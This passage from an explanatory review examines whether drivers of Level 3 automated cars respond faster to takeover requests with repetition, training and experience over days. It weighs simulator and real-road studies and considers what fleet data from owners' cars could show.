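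### When the time budget stays the same

Drivers get faster with repetition even when the time budget stays the same, so differences in urgency cannot explain the effect. Zhang and colleagues' one-second improvement and Gold's learning curve both account for differences in the time budget.

Someone who thinks motivation explains takeover times could reply that the same time budget feels shorter at the second request. A driver may not realise at first how little time she has. After a narrow escape she knows, so she hurries the next time even if she is no better at taking over.

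The quality of drivers' takeovers is some evidence against this. Drivers in Gold's data braked and steered more gently with repetition, whereas drivers who were merely hurrying might be expected to do both more harshly. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a driver who starts sooner for any reason has more time left for a gentle manoeuvre.

Researchers could test the urgency explanation more directly by telling drivers exactly how much time they will have and asking them to respond as fast as they safely can from the first request. If drivers still got faster with repeated requests, a growing sense of urgency would be an unlikely cause.

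## Whether drivers gain a skill or only expect the next request

A driver who has received two takeover requests in the past 20 minutes has good reason to expect a third. She may respond faster to it because she has learned how to take over, or only because she was waiting for it.

Whether repeated requests teach a driver a skill or only lead her to expect the next one matters if she owns the car and goes weeks without an unexpected request. If she has gained a skill, she should still respond faster than a beginner, even to a hazard she has never met, but if she was only expecting another request, the gain should vanish once requests become rare and unpredictable.

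Training experiments suggest that drivers learn something, because those who prepare respond faster to their first request. But expecting a request also seems to make drivers faster, and preparation may lead them to expect one.

### What a driver could be learning

A single takeover can teach a driver several things at once. The table lists some of them, with a test that would isolate each.

| What the driver may have gained | How to test it separately |
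|---|---|
| She knows what the signal means | Play and explain the signal in a parked car before the drive |
| She can switch the automation off | Let her switch it off several times without a request |
| She knows where to put her phone | Let her practise putting it down when a light comes on, without driving |
| She can read this particular hazard | Show her videos of blocked lanes and ask what she would do |
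| She expects another request | Give two groups equal practice, then lead only one of them to expect more requests |

For the first four tests, researchers would compare the driver's first response with that of someone without such preparation. Testing expectancy requires some deception. After several takeovers, researchers could tell one group that the experiment is over and the car will drive them back to the start, then issue one more request. Drivers who had only been waiting for requests would respond about as slowly as beginners, while those who had gained a skill would still be faster.

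### How much expectancy helps

Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over 0.54 seconds faster on average when they could anticipate the request. This figure comes from four or five studies, too few to reach significance on their test even if every study found faster takeovers. It fits older research on manual driving, in which expectancy has an important influence on how quickly people brake.

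The average combines different kinds of anticipation. Some drivers received requests at regular intervals, while others could tell from the traffic or the weather that one was likely. A driver who expects a request because the last three came five minutes apart will lose that advantage in everyday driving, where requests don't follow a schedule. But if she has learned to expect a request in heavy rain, she has gained a skill she can use for years.

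An expectancy effect of 0.54 seconds is slightly larger than the 0.44 seconds that drivers save between their first and second requests on Gold's learning curve. Expectancy could therefore, in principle, explain all of that gain and about half of the one-second gain in the meta-analysis.

Drivers' growing expectation of a request probably explains less of the change in their response times than it would if they had not expected one at first. People who volunteer for an experiment on automated driving are likely to expect a request before the first one arrives, and all of Gold's drivers had already experienced at least one before the test drive. A second request can still raise that expectation.

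Gold's data on glances also count against the idea that drivers only learn to expect the next request. A driver who is waiting for a request should look up sooner when it comes, but Gold's practised drivers did not. Expectation could still have helped them after that first glance, because the hazard was always the same, and a driver who expects a blocked lane can plan to change lanes before she looks up.

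### How often requests come

Researchers schedule requests close together to collect enough data in one visit. In the 2025 experiment at Saitama University, for example, each of the eight requests came after two to five minutes of automated driving. If the average wait was 3.5 minutes, the chance of a request in any minute was nearly 30%.

If an owner receives one unexpected request for every 20 hours of automated driving, her chance of a request in any given minute is 1 in 1,200, more than 300 times lower than in the experiment. The real rate will depend on the car, the roads and the weather, but she would have little reason to sit waiting for a request.

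Planned requests should be much more common. If she leaves the motorway at the same exit every day, the car will ask her to take over there each time, and she will know the request is coming. Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi (2020), in *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars*, likewise expect non-critical handovers to make up most of a driver's interactions with the automation. They think critical takeovers are too infrequent for the right response to become automatic.

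An owner would therefore get plenty of practice with the signal and the controls but very little with emergencies. She would also face an emergency when she least expected a request, whereas drivers in experiments face one when they are most prepared.

### What a more informative alert can teach

*Driver compliance to take-over requests with different auditory outputs in conditional automation* (Forster, Naujoks and colleagues, 2017) suggests that drivers have less to learn from their first takeover when the alert is more informative. In the experiment, seventeen people each took two simulated drives of about 10 minutes while reading a magazine. Each drive included one takeover request, 20 seconds before the car reached confusing lane markings.

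In one study, each driver made two drives. On one, the takeover request consisted of warning tones and a visual display. On the other, a voice also said that the lane ahead was unclear and asked the driver to take over soon. Drivers who started without the voice were much faster on their second drive at putting down their magazine, taking the wheel and switching off the automation. Drivers who heard the voice first responded about as quickly on both drives.

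Drivers who started with the tones are unlikely to have improved by learning which buttons to press, because everyone practised switching the automation on and off before each drive. The alert made no difference to how soon drivers first looked at the road, which fits the idea that they saved time on understanding.

But every driver changed alerts between the two drives, so the experiment mixes the effects of practice and the voice. Suppose practice always saves 2 seconds, the voice always saves another 2, and a beginner who hears only the tones takes 10 seconds.

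| Order of alerts | First drive | Second drive | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tones alone, then voice | 10 s | 6 s | 4 s faster |
| Voice, then tones alone | 8 s | 8 s | None |

These invented times reproduce the pattern the researchers found, even though both groups learn equally from the first drive. The drivers who heard the voice first also improve with practice, but losing the voice cancels the gain. Researchers would have to give some drivers the same alert twice to find out whether a clear alert leaves less to learn. The drivers in the study also had plenty of time, and took 8 to 10 seconds on average to switch off the automation, so the result may not apply to emergencies.

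Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, tracked how useful an informative alert was over a much longer series. The 45 participants watched videos of a car driving itself along an empty four-lane road. A cue appeared after 2 to 7 seconds, followed by an instruction to change lane or speed, and participants responded by pressing one of two buttons. Only some cues showed whether the instruction would be about lane or speed.

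Over 240 trials, participants took 0.59 seconds on average to respond after an informative cue and 0.63 seconds after an uninformative one. The advantage of the informative cue shrank with practice but never disappeared.

In half the trials, participants had to decide whether a string of letters was a real word before responding to the driving instruction, a task meant to represent an interruption such as a phone call. On average, this task reduced the advantage of an informative cue from 0.050 to 0.037 seconds, but the reduction was significant only between about a fifth of the way and about halfway through the experiment. An average over a whole session can therefore hide an effect that appears and then disappears with practice.

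However, button presses in response to videos are weak evidence about driving. The participants had no car to control or crash to avoid. They were already looking at the screen and had nothing to put down, so they skipped much of what makes a real takeover slow. They had also seen the cue for three-quarters of a second before the instruction appeared, so the 0.59 seconds is not comparable to a takeover time.

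The experiment also can't show whether drivers gained a skill or only learned to expect a request, because one came on every trial. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that requests on the road are much harder to predict, and they don't know whether the changes they found with practice would also occur there.

### Training in place of the first request

If drivers gain useful knowledge from their first takeover, training might provide it before they need it. Zhang and colleagues recommend preparing and training drivers instead of designing new kinds of alert. They expect new alerts to shorten takeover times only slightly.

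In a 2017 simulator experiment, Hergeth, Lorenz and Krems compared four groups of drivers. One group had no introduction to takeover requests, one read a description, one experienced them in practice, and one had both. All the drivers then faced two takeover situations. Preparation helped more in the first situation than in the second, which would be expected if unprepared drivers learned from the first takeover much of what the others already knew.

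Ebnali and colleagues report that the description helped more than the practice in the first situation. Drivers who had only practised and drivers with no preparation both came closer to a collision in the first situation than in the second. This suggests that drivers lacked knowledge more than physical skill. The unprepared drivers also reported the most trust in the automation, so they may have been less wary.

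Ebnali and colleagues gave three groups of 21 people about an hour of training. One group watched videos and read explanations. The other two practised takeovers in a virtual reality headset, one with a game controller and the other with a steering wheel and pedals. A fourth group had no training. Everyone then drove a simulated Level 3 car that sometimes requested a takeover 10 seconds before reaching a blocked lane. The table shows takeover times for the first of these requests.

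| Training | Average takeover time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.63 s | 2.23 s |
| Video and text | 3.72 s | 1.35 s |
| Virtual reality, game controller | 2.94 s | 0.53 s |
| Virtual reality, wheel and pedals | 2.83 s | 0.95 s |

Practice in virtual reality made drivers about 1.7 to 1.8 seconds faster, a larger gain than from a single earlier takeover in the meta-analysis. Trained drivers' times also varied much less, so training probably prevented many of the slowest responses. Untrained drivers caught up after a couple of requests, and by the second request for a blocked lane the groups no longer differed significantly.

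Practice with a game controller shortened response times about as much as practice with a wheel and pedals, even though the controller group had never practised moving their hands and feet to a car's controls. The time they saved must therefore have come mostly from knowing what to do. However, only the group that had practised with a wheel and pedals held a steadier position in the lane after the first takeover. So drivers may be able to learn to respond promptly from almost any kind of practice, but need realistic controls to learn to steer well afterwards.

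Training may become a normal part of buying a Level 3 car. Wang, Wang and colleagues report in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving* that China's Ministry of Public Security issued guidelines in 2025 requiring carmakers to train users of Level 2 and Level 3 systems. Their 2026 simulator experiment tested how much practice helps drivers who have already received good instruction.

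The 48 participants had held a licence for no more than a year. They all experienced one takeover request in a practice drive, then split into three groups. The first group received only basic information about using the system. The second also learned about the limits of Level 3 cars, past crashes and the driver's legal responsibility. The third received the same instruction as the second and practised four takeovers with feedback. In the test drive, everyone faced four requests, caused by roadworks or fog, with 6 or 10 seconds to respond.

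Drivers given only the fuller instruction switched off the automation 0.85 seconds sooner than drivers given basic information, and those who also practised did so 0.82 seconds sooner, so the four practice takeovers seem to have saved no extra time. On Gold's learning curve, they should have saved about half a second, because the practised drivers faced their sixth to ninth requests in the test while the others faced their second to fifth. The experiment would probably have detected a gain that large, according to a rough calculation from the published statistics.

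This might mean that instruction had already taught drivers whatever they would have learned from practice. But it also made them more watchful. Before the requests, drivers given the fuller instruction spent more of their time looking at the road ahead than those given basic information. The difference was 11 percentage points for the group without practice and 13 for the group with it. Both groups also looked up sooner when a request came. Repetition had no such effect on Gold's drivers, so instruction and repeated requests may speed drivers up in different ways.

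This kind of watchfulness is closer to expectancy than to skill. Participants had just heard about crashes and legal liability, and the researchers had told everyone to supervise the car, which a Level 3 driver doesn't have to do. An owner who received the same instruction might watch the road closely for a few days and then go back to using a tablet. Wang and colleagues tested drivers only immediately after training, so they could not tell how long the effect lasts.

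Drivers who had practised takeovers also stayed about 11 centimetres closer to the centre of the lane on average than the group given basic information, and found the takeovers less demanding. Instruction alone had no significant effect on either measure. Watching the road more before a request doesn't by itself teach drivers to steer, so these gains look more like a skill than an expectation of the next request.

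Neither experiment fully rules out that drivers responded faster because they expected a request. A person who has just spent an hour learning about takeovers is likely to expect one. Researchers could check this by giving the comparison group an equally long warning that requests are coming, without explaining how to respond. If that group responded as quickly as the trained drivers, the training would have taught those drivers little about taking over.

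### Whether the gain carries over to a new hazard

A driver who has learned to take over should respond faster even when the hazard changes. To test this, researchers could give one group four takeover requests prompted by a broken-down car and then a fifth prompted by roadworks. A second group would face roadworks all five times.

Suppose that drivers take 3.5 seconds to respond to roadworks at their first request and 2.5 seconds by their fifth. If drivers who had previously met only broken-down cars took 2.8 seconds to respond to their first roadworks, about 70% of the gain would have carried over. If they took 3.5 seconds, none of it would have, which would also count against simple expectancy, because these drivers would have had just as much reason to expect another request.

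The experiments described here only partly distinguish skill from expectation. Radlmayr's drivers faced a different situation at each request and did not get faster, which suggests that little carried over, though fatigue may have hidden an improvement.

The untrained drivers tested by Ebnali and colleagues provide some evidence that drivers gain a skill. They also received requests before planned exits, and their average takeover time for these fell from 4.17 seconds on the first request to 2.81 seconds on the third. A planned exit has no obstacle to recognise, so better hazard recognition can't explain that gain. The drivers may have become familiar with the signal and the controls, which are the same whatever the reason for a request, so that knowledge should carry over to other situations. However, the requests came close together, so expecting the next one could also have shortened their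 times.

Knowledge from the virtual reality training can carry over to different equipment. People who had practised with a headset and a game controller responded faster in a driving simulator with different controls. But the training covered both urgent and planned takeovers, so the result doesn't show how drivers would respond to a kind of hazard they had never practised.

Rules that suit only one hazard are the least likely to help drivers with a different one. A driver who has steered around four broken-down cars might start to change lanes at the fifth request too, even if roadworks have closed both her lane and the next one. Her takeover time would be short, but changing lanes would be the wrong response.

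## Whether the gain lasts over days and on real roads

Most of the evidence on repetition comes from studies in which drivers visited a simulator once. Owners would use a Level 3 car for years, with nights, holidays and ordinary driving between requests, so practice would help them little if its benefit faded by the next morning.

A few researchers have tested the same drivers over several days. On a German highway, drivers became 0.72 seconds faster over three consecutive days. In a simulator, drivers' takeover times did not change steadily over six sessions, although they looked at the road less and used their hands more for other things. These studies lasted days, so they don't measure how an owner responds after months.

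### Six sessions in a simulator

Metz, Wörle and colleagues (2020), in *Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur*, invited 31 drivers to a moving-base simulator on six different days. The drivers could bring things to read or eat and switch the automation on and off as they liked. Four of the drives lasted about half an hour and included two to five takeover requests each, for reasons such as roadworks, missing lane markings and motorway exits. Every request came 15 seconds before the car reached its limit. The researchers excluded the other two drives, which were long and monotonous, from their analysis of changes over time.

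While the car drove, the drivers spent 32% of their time in the first session on tasks that occupied their hands, and 63% in the sixth. The share of time they spent looking at the road fell from 30% to 20%. Their trust rose until the fourth session and then fell slightly.

Their takeover times, however, neither improved nor worsened steadily across the sessions, though they were slowest in the second. In every session, drivers looked at the road within a second on average, had their hands on the wheel after two to three seconds and switched off the automation after three to four. Takeover quality did not improve either. Experts who rated the videos judged 31% to 42% of takeovers in each session good or perfect, with the highest share in the first.

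Metz and colleagues suggest that the drivers may have received too few requests to learn from, or that how and when they responded depended largely on each situation. With 15 seconds to respond, the drivers also had little reason to hurry.

Practice may still have helped drivers respond faster without changing the average takeover time. By the sixth session, their hands were occupied for an extra 31% of the automated time. If busy hands delay a takeover by the 1.33 seconds that Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found for handheld devices, this change alone would add about 0.4 seconds to the average. Since the average barely moved, practice could have shortened takeovers by roughly the same amount.

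The analysis also left out some of the best-prepared takeovers. The navigation system announced exits and motorway junctions before the car issued its request, and drivers learned in the first session to take over at the announcement. When they did, they had no takeover time, because it is measured from the request.

### Three days on a German highway

The best evidence that a gain can last overnight comes from a study on a real road. In *Repeated conditionally automated driving on the road*, Dillmann, Den Hartigh and colleagues (2023) took 21 people along a commuter highway for 50 minutes on each of three consecutive days. A person secretly controlled the car, as in DEKRA's test-track study. This "Wizard of Oz" method lets researchers study Level 3 on public roads without a working Level 3 car.

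Drivers took about 5.62 seconds to respond to non-urgent requests. Their response times did not change during a ride, but fell by an average of 0.72 seconds over the three rides.

Drivers improved from day to day but not within a ride. The effects of practice and monotony may have cancelled out during each ride, and a night's rest may then have removed the tiredness but not the learning. The gaze results fit this explanation, because drivers looked away from the road more as each ride went on but not more from one ride to the next.

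For example, the same pattern could appear if practice cut response times by 0.36 seconds over a ride, monotony added 0.36 seconds by the end of it, and sleep removed only the effect of monotony. These numbers are invented.

| Ride | Takeover time at the start | Takeover time at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 5.98 s | 5.98 s |
| Second day | 5.62 s | 5.62 s |
| Third day | 5.26 s | 5.26 s |

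The first day's data alone would not show this learning. But with only 21 drivers in the experiment, a small improvement within each ride could also have gone undetected.

The result does not show whether drivers gained a skill or only expected the next request. They could not still have been alert from a takeover a few minutes earlier, but they knew they were returning to the same experiment and could have expected more requests as soon as they got into the car.

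At the end of the third ride, the drivers received one urgent request. They took 5.28 seconds on average to respond, which was not significantly different from their times for the relaxed requests in the same ride. This seems to conflict with the evidence that drivers respond faster in urgent situations. However, researchers can't safely put an obstacle in front of volunteers on a public highway, so the urgency probably came from the alert alone, and a driver who looked up would have seen ordinary traffic and no reason to rush.

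### Steering over a working week

Drivers' steering after a takeover improved over five days in an experiment at the University of Nottingham. In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour*, Large, Burnett and colleagues (2019) asked 49 people to make the same simulated commute every day from Monday to Friday. The car drove itself for about 20 minutes of each half-hour journey. Drivers received a warning to prepare 60 seconds before the handover, then the takeover request 10 seconds before it. On Thursday, bad weather forced an emergency handover with only the 10-second request.

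On Monday, drivers drifted on average more than 2 metres left of the lane centre after taking over, and were still partly outside their lane 10 seconds later. On Tuesday and Wednesday, they took about 8 seconds to get fully back into their lane. On Thursday and Friday, they stayed inside it throughout. They drifted least on Thursday, after the emergency, perhaps because the alarm had made them more alert.

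Since each driver took over only once a day, the improvement must have lasted from one day to the next. But some of it may have come from getting used to the simulator's controls, since the simulator did not move and drivers steered it themselves for about 10 minutes a day. Metz and colleagues avoided this problem by training all their participants extensively in the simulator beforehand, and found no improvement in takeover quality. A comparison group that drove manually all week would have shown how much of the Nottingham improvement came from practice at taking over.

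Large and colleagues did not report takeover times for each day. Drivers' steering after takeovers improved over the week, but the share of automated time they spent looking at the road fell from about a third on Monday to less than a fifth on Friday. Their trust also rose over the week, even after the emergency.

### When the novelty wears off

People trying an automated car for the first time may behave differently from owners. In *First encounter effects in testing of highly automated vehicles*, Andersson, Habibovic and Rizgary (2021) had eight drivers visit a Swedish test track twice, a week apart. The drivers were exhilarated on the first visit. On the second, they behaved more neutrally, relaxed sooner and spent more time looking away from the road. The car was Level 4 and the researchers did not report takeover times, but the finding suggests that drivers in single-visit studies are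 unusually attentive.

On real roads, this kind of change can continue for weeks. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* describes a four-week trial of Level 2 cars with 29 people. In two of the three groups, drivers using the automation were more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel in the last two weeks than in the first two. The third group did so often from the start. Level 2 drivers are required to watch the road, while Level 3 drivers are allowed to look away when the automation is driving.

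A short experiment could miss a later slowdown, because practice and inattention may develop at different speeds. On Gold's learning curve, most of the improvement in takeover time comes in the first few requests. If drivers' attention keeps declining for weeks, their takeover times could fall at first and then slowly rise again after a typical experiment has ended. Metz and colleagues cite a model in which people take three to four weeks to learn a driver assistance system and keep adjusting to it for up to two years. They expect people to adapt to Level 3 faster because drivers experience the system continuously while it drives, but takeovers are still rare and brief.

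### Takeovers in real cars

Several experiments by Chalmers University of Technology and Volvo Cars used real vehicles with a human driver operating a second set of controls from the back seat. Only the experiment on public roads measured the effect of repeated takeover requests. Thirty Volvo employees drove around Gothenburg for about an hour and received four takeover requests, each after roughly five minutes of automated driving.

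*Driver Response to Take-Over Requests in Real Traffic* (2023) reports that all the drivers switched off the automation within 10 seconds. Their response depended more on where they were looking when the request came than on how many requests they had already received. Pipkorn's doctoral thesis, *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (2022), which covers the same experiment, adds that drivers looking at a phone or another non-driving task were generally later at every step of the response than drivers looking at the road.

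The experiment probably missed the largest gain from practice, because participants had already practiced before their first measured response. They had switched the automation on and off several times in a parked car and on a short drive.

*Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2022) analysed where the same drivers looked. One second after a request, drivers were looking at the road ahead in only 8% of cases, because the alert drew their eyes to the instrument display. They did not watch the road as much as in manual driving until about 15 seconds after the request, well after they had taken control. None of this improved significantly over the four requests. Drivers typically spent 35% to 37% of the six seconds after each request looking at the road.

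Some drivers in the experiment switched off the automation without having looked at the road ahead, which is a reason to be wary of faster takeover times. If practice makes drivers quicker at pressing the buttons but not at checking the traffic, they become responsible for the car while knowing less about what is around it.

Researchers have used test tracks to study different questions. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) compared takeovers after 4.5 and 14 minutes of automated driving. Seventeen people experienced both durations, in varying order, while playing a game on a tablet. They took an average of 2.91 seconds to switch off the automation after the shorter drive and 3.53 seconds after the longer one.

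Much of the difference came from four drivers whose first attempt to take over after the long stretch failed. Taking over required holding down two buttons for 0.6 seconds, and they let go too soon. Without these four, the average after the long stretch was 3.12 seconds. Three of them had already taken over correctly once in the test. All four had practised the procedure that day, which suggests that an owner who has not used her car's automation for a month could easily make the same mistake. Pipkorn and colleagues expect regular use to solve the problem. A car that lets drivers take over simply by steering or braking would also solve it.

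*It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) varied how early the request came. According to Pipkorn's thesis, drivers took about equally long to switch off the automation whether they received the request 9 or 18 seconds before they would reach an obstacle. Based on the simulator evidence, the extra 9 seconds should have made them about 2.4 seconds slower. But a vehicle in front hid the obstacle when the request came, so drivers couldn't use it to judge how long they could wait. They also had to press buttons before they could steer or brake. Time budgets may therefore affect takeover times less when drivers can't yet see the problem.

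In the Chalmers experiments where the car issued requests, drivers took an average of 2.9 to 4.1 seconds to switch off the automation, but the slowest driver took 11.6 seconds. Under UN Regulation 157, a car may already have begun its emergency stop by then.

Other teams' road experiments suggest that drivers benefit from experience. Pipkorn compares the Gothenburg results with a 2022 study by Rydström and colleagues in San Francisco, where untrained drivers took considerably longer to take over. She thinks the lack of training is probably the reason, though the traffic and the cars also differed. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues cite work by Rydström's team and by Dillmann and colleagues as evidence that drivers get faster from one ride to the next. They also cite a 2017 study by Eriksson and colleagues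 in which people responded faster on the road than in a simulator. That comparison shows how the setting affects takeover times, but not how repetition does.

### What a simulator leaves out

Drivers can't be hurt in a simulator, and Pipkorn points out that people perceive less risk there and may behave less cautiously as a result. If a driver responds slowly to the first request because she is in no danger, she can speed up more at the second. On a real road she would probably respond quickly from the start, as the faster responses in Eriksson's study suggest, and so have less room to improve. A simulator may therefore exaggerate the early gain.

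A simulator study may also miss a later slowdown in responses. Someone who is nervous in her new car will watch the road for the first few weeks. After months without an incident, she may stop watching and take longer to respond. A simulator is poorly suited to showing that change because the driver has little to be nervous about from the start.

Simulator experiments also present takeover requests close together, so drivers expect the next one and have little time to forget what they learned. *Highly automated driving* (2025) warns that several takeovers in one session can lead to overlearning. These effects make the gain from repetition look larger than a car owner should expect.

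Ordinary tiredness is harder to assess. Volunteers often arrive rested, while owners also drive home after a long day or a bad night. Studies that leave out those drives miss some of the slowest responses, which makes practised drivers look faster than they would be. But a simulated motorway is often duller than a real one, and if it tires drivers sooner, simulator studies underestimate the gain from practice.

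In a simulator without realistic motion, drivers can't feel how hard they are braking or turning. Pipkorn notes that drivers in some simulator studies braked and swerved much more sharply after automated driving than after manual driving, but that the difference was small on the test track. Some of the apparent improvement in takeover quality in a simulator could therefore come from drivers learning to control the simulator.

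However, that contrast may come from the timing of the requests rather than from the simulator. In the simulator studies, the request usually came when the hazard appeared, so drivers had to put down their task and avoid a crash at once. On the test track, the request came several seconds before the hazard appeared. Pipkorn proposes running the same experiment in both settings to find out which difference matters. To apply this to repetition, researchers would have to give drivers in both settings the same number of requests at the same intervals, then compare how much each group improved.

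On balance, these differences suggest that an owner of a Level 3 car would gain less from repetition than drivers do in a simulator. The simulator's lack of motion and low risk should matter most for the first few takeovers, while the close spacing of requests should matter for all of them. Only the dullness of simulated roads clearly suggests that an owner would gain more.

### What owners' cars could show

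Cars in everyday use could provide the long records that experiments lack, but Mercedes and BMW, which had both sold Level 3 systems in Germany, have reportedly retreated from them. Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that manufacturers have paused such systems because of weak demand, high costs and the narrow conditions in which they work. Some makers present the pause as temporary, and Regulation 157 still allows them to seek approval. Meanwhile, fewer new owners will build up years of experience that researchers could study.

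Even a modest fleet of 10,000 cars, each issuing one takeover request per working day, would record about 2.5 million takeovers in a year, far more than all the experiments so far. To find out whether the gain from practice lasts, a carmaker could compare each owner's second response with their 200th. If takeover times vary by about 0.87 seconds, the typical error in Gold's equation, roughly 1,200 owners would give an 80% chance of detecting a 0.1-second change.

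The takeover times that manufacturers have released do not allow this comparison. Liang and colleagues cite an average for each of four manufacturers, and we can't tell from these averages whether any driver became faster or slower. The overall average is close to the lowest of the four, so most of the takeovers must have come from manufacturers with fast times, and it is a poor measure of how quickly drivers of the other cars respond.

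Detailed records from owners could mislead because people who find takeovers stressful may stop using the automation, so the owners who reach their 200th request would be those who cope best with takeovers. A carmaker would therefore have to compare early and late responses from the same people, and even then the result would apply only to those who kept using the system. It would also have to separate planned exits from unexpected requests. Otherwise, if an owner began to use the automation mainly on her daily commute, her responses would seem to change only because the mix of requests had changed.

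Researchers could not tell from takeover times alone why an owner had slowed down. A Chinese standard, GB 44721-2026, could help because it requires Level 3 cars to monitor the driver's ability to take over. It is due to apply from July 2027. If carmakers kept those readings with the time of each request and response, researchers could compare early and later takeovers when the owner was equally alert, and see how much of any change came from practice.
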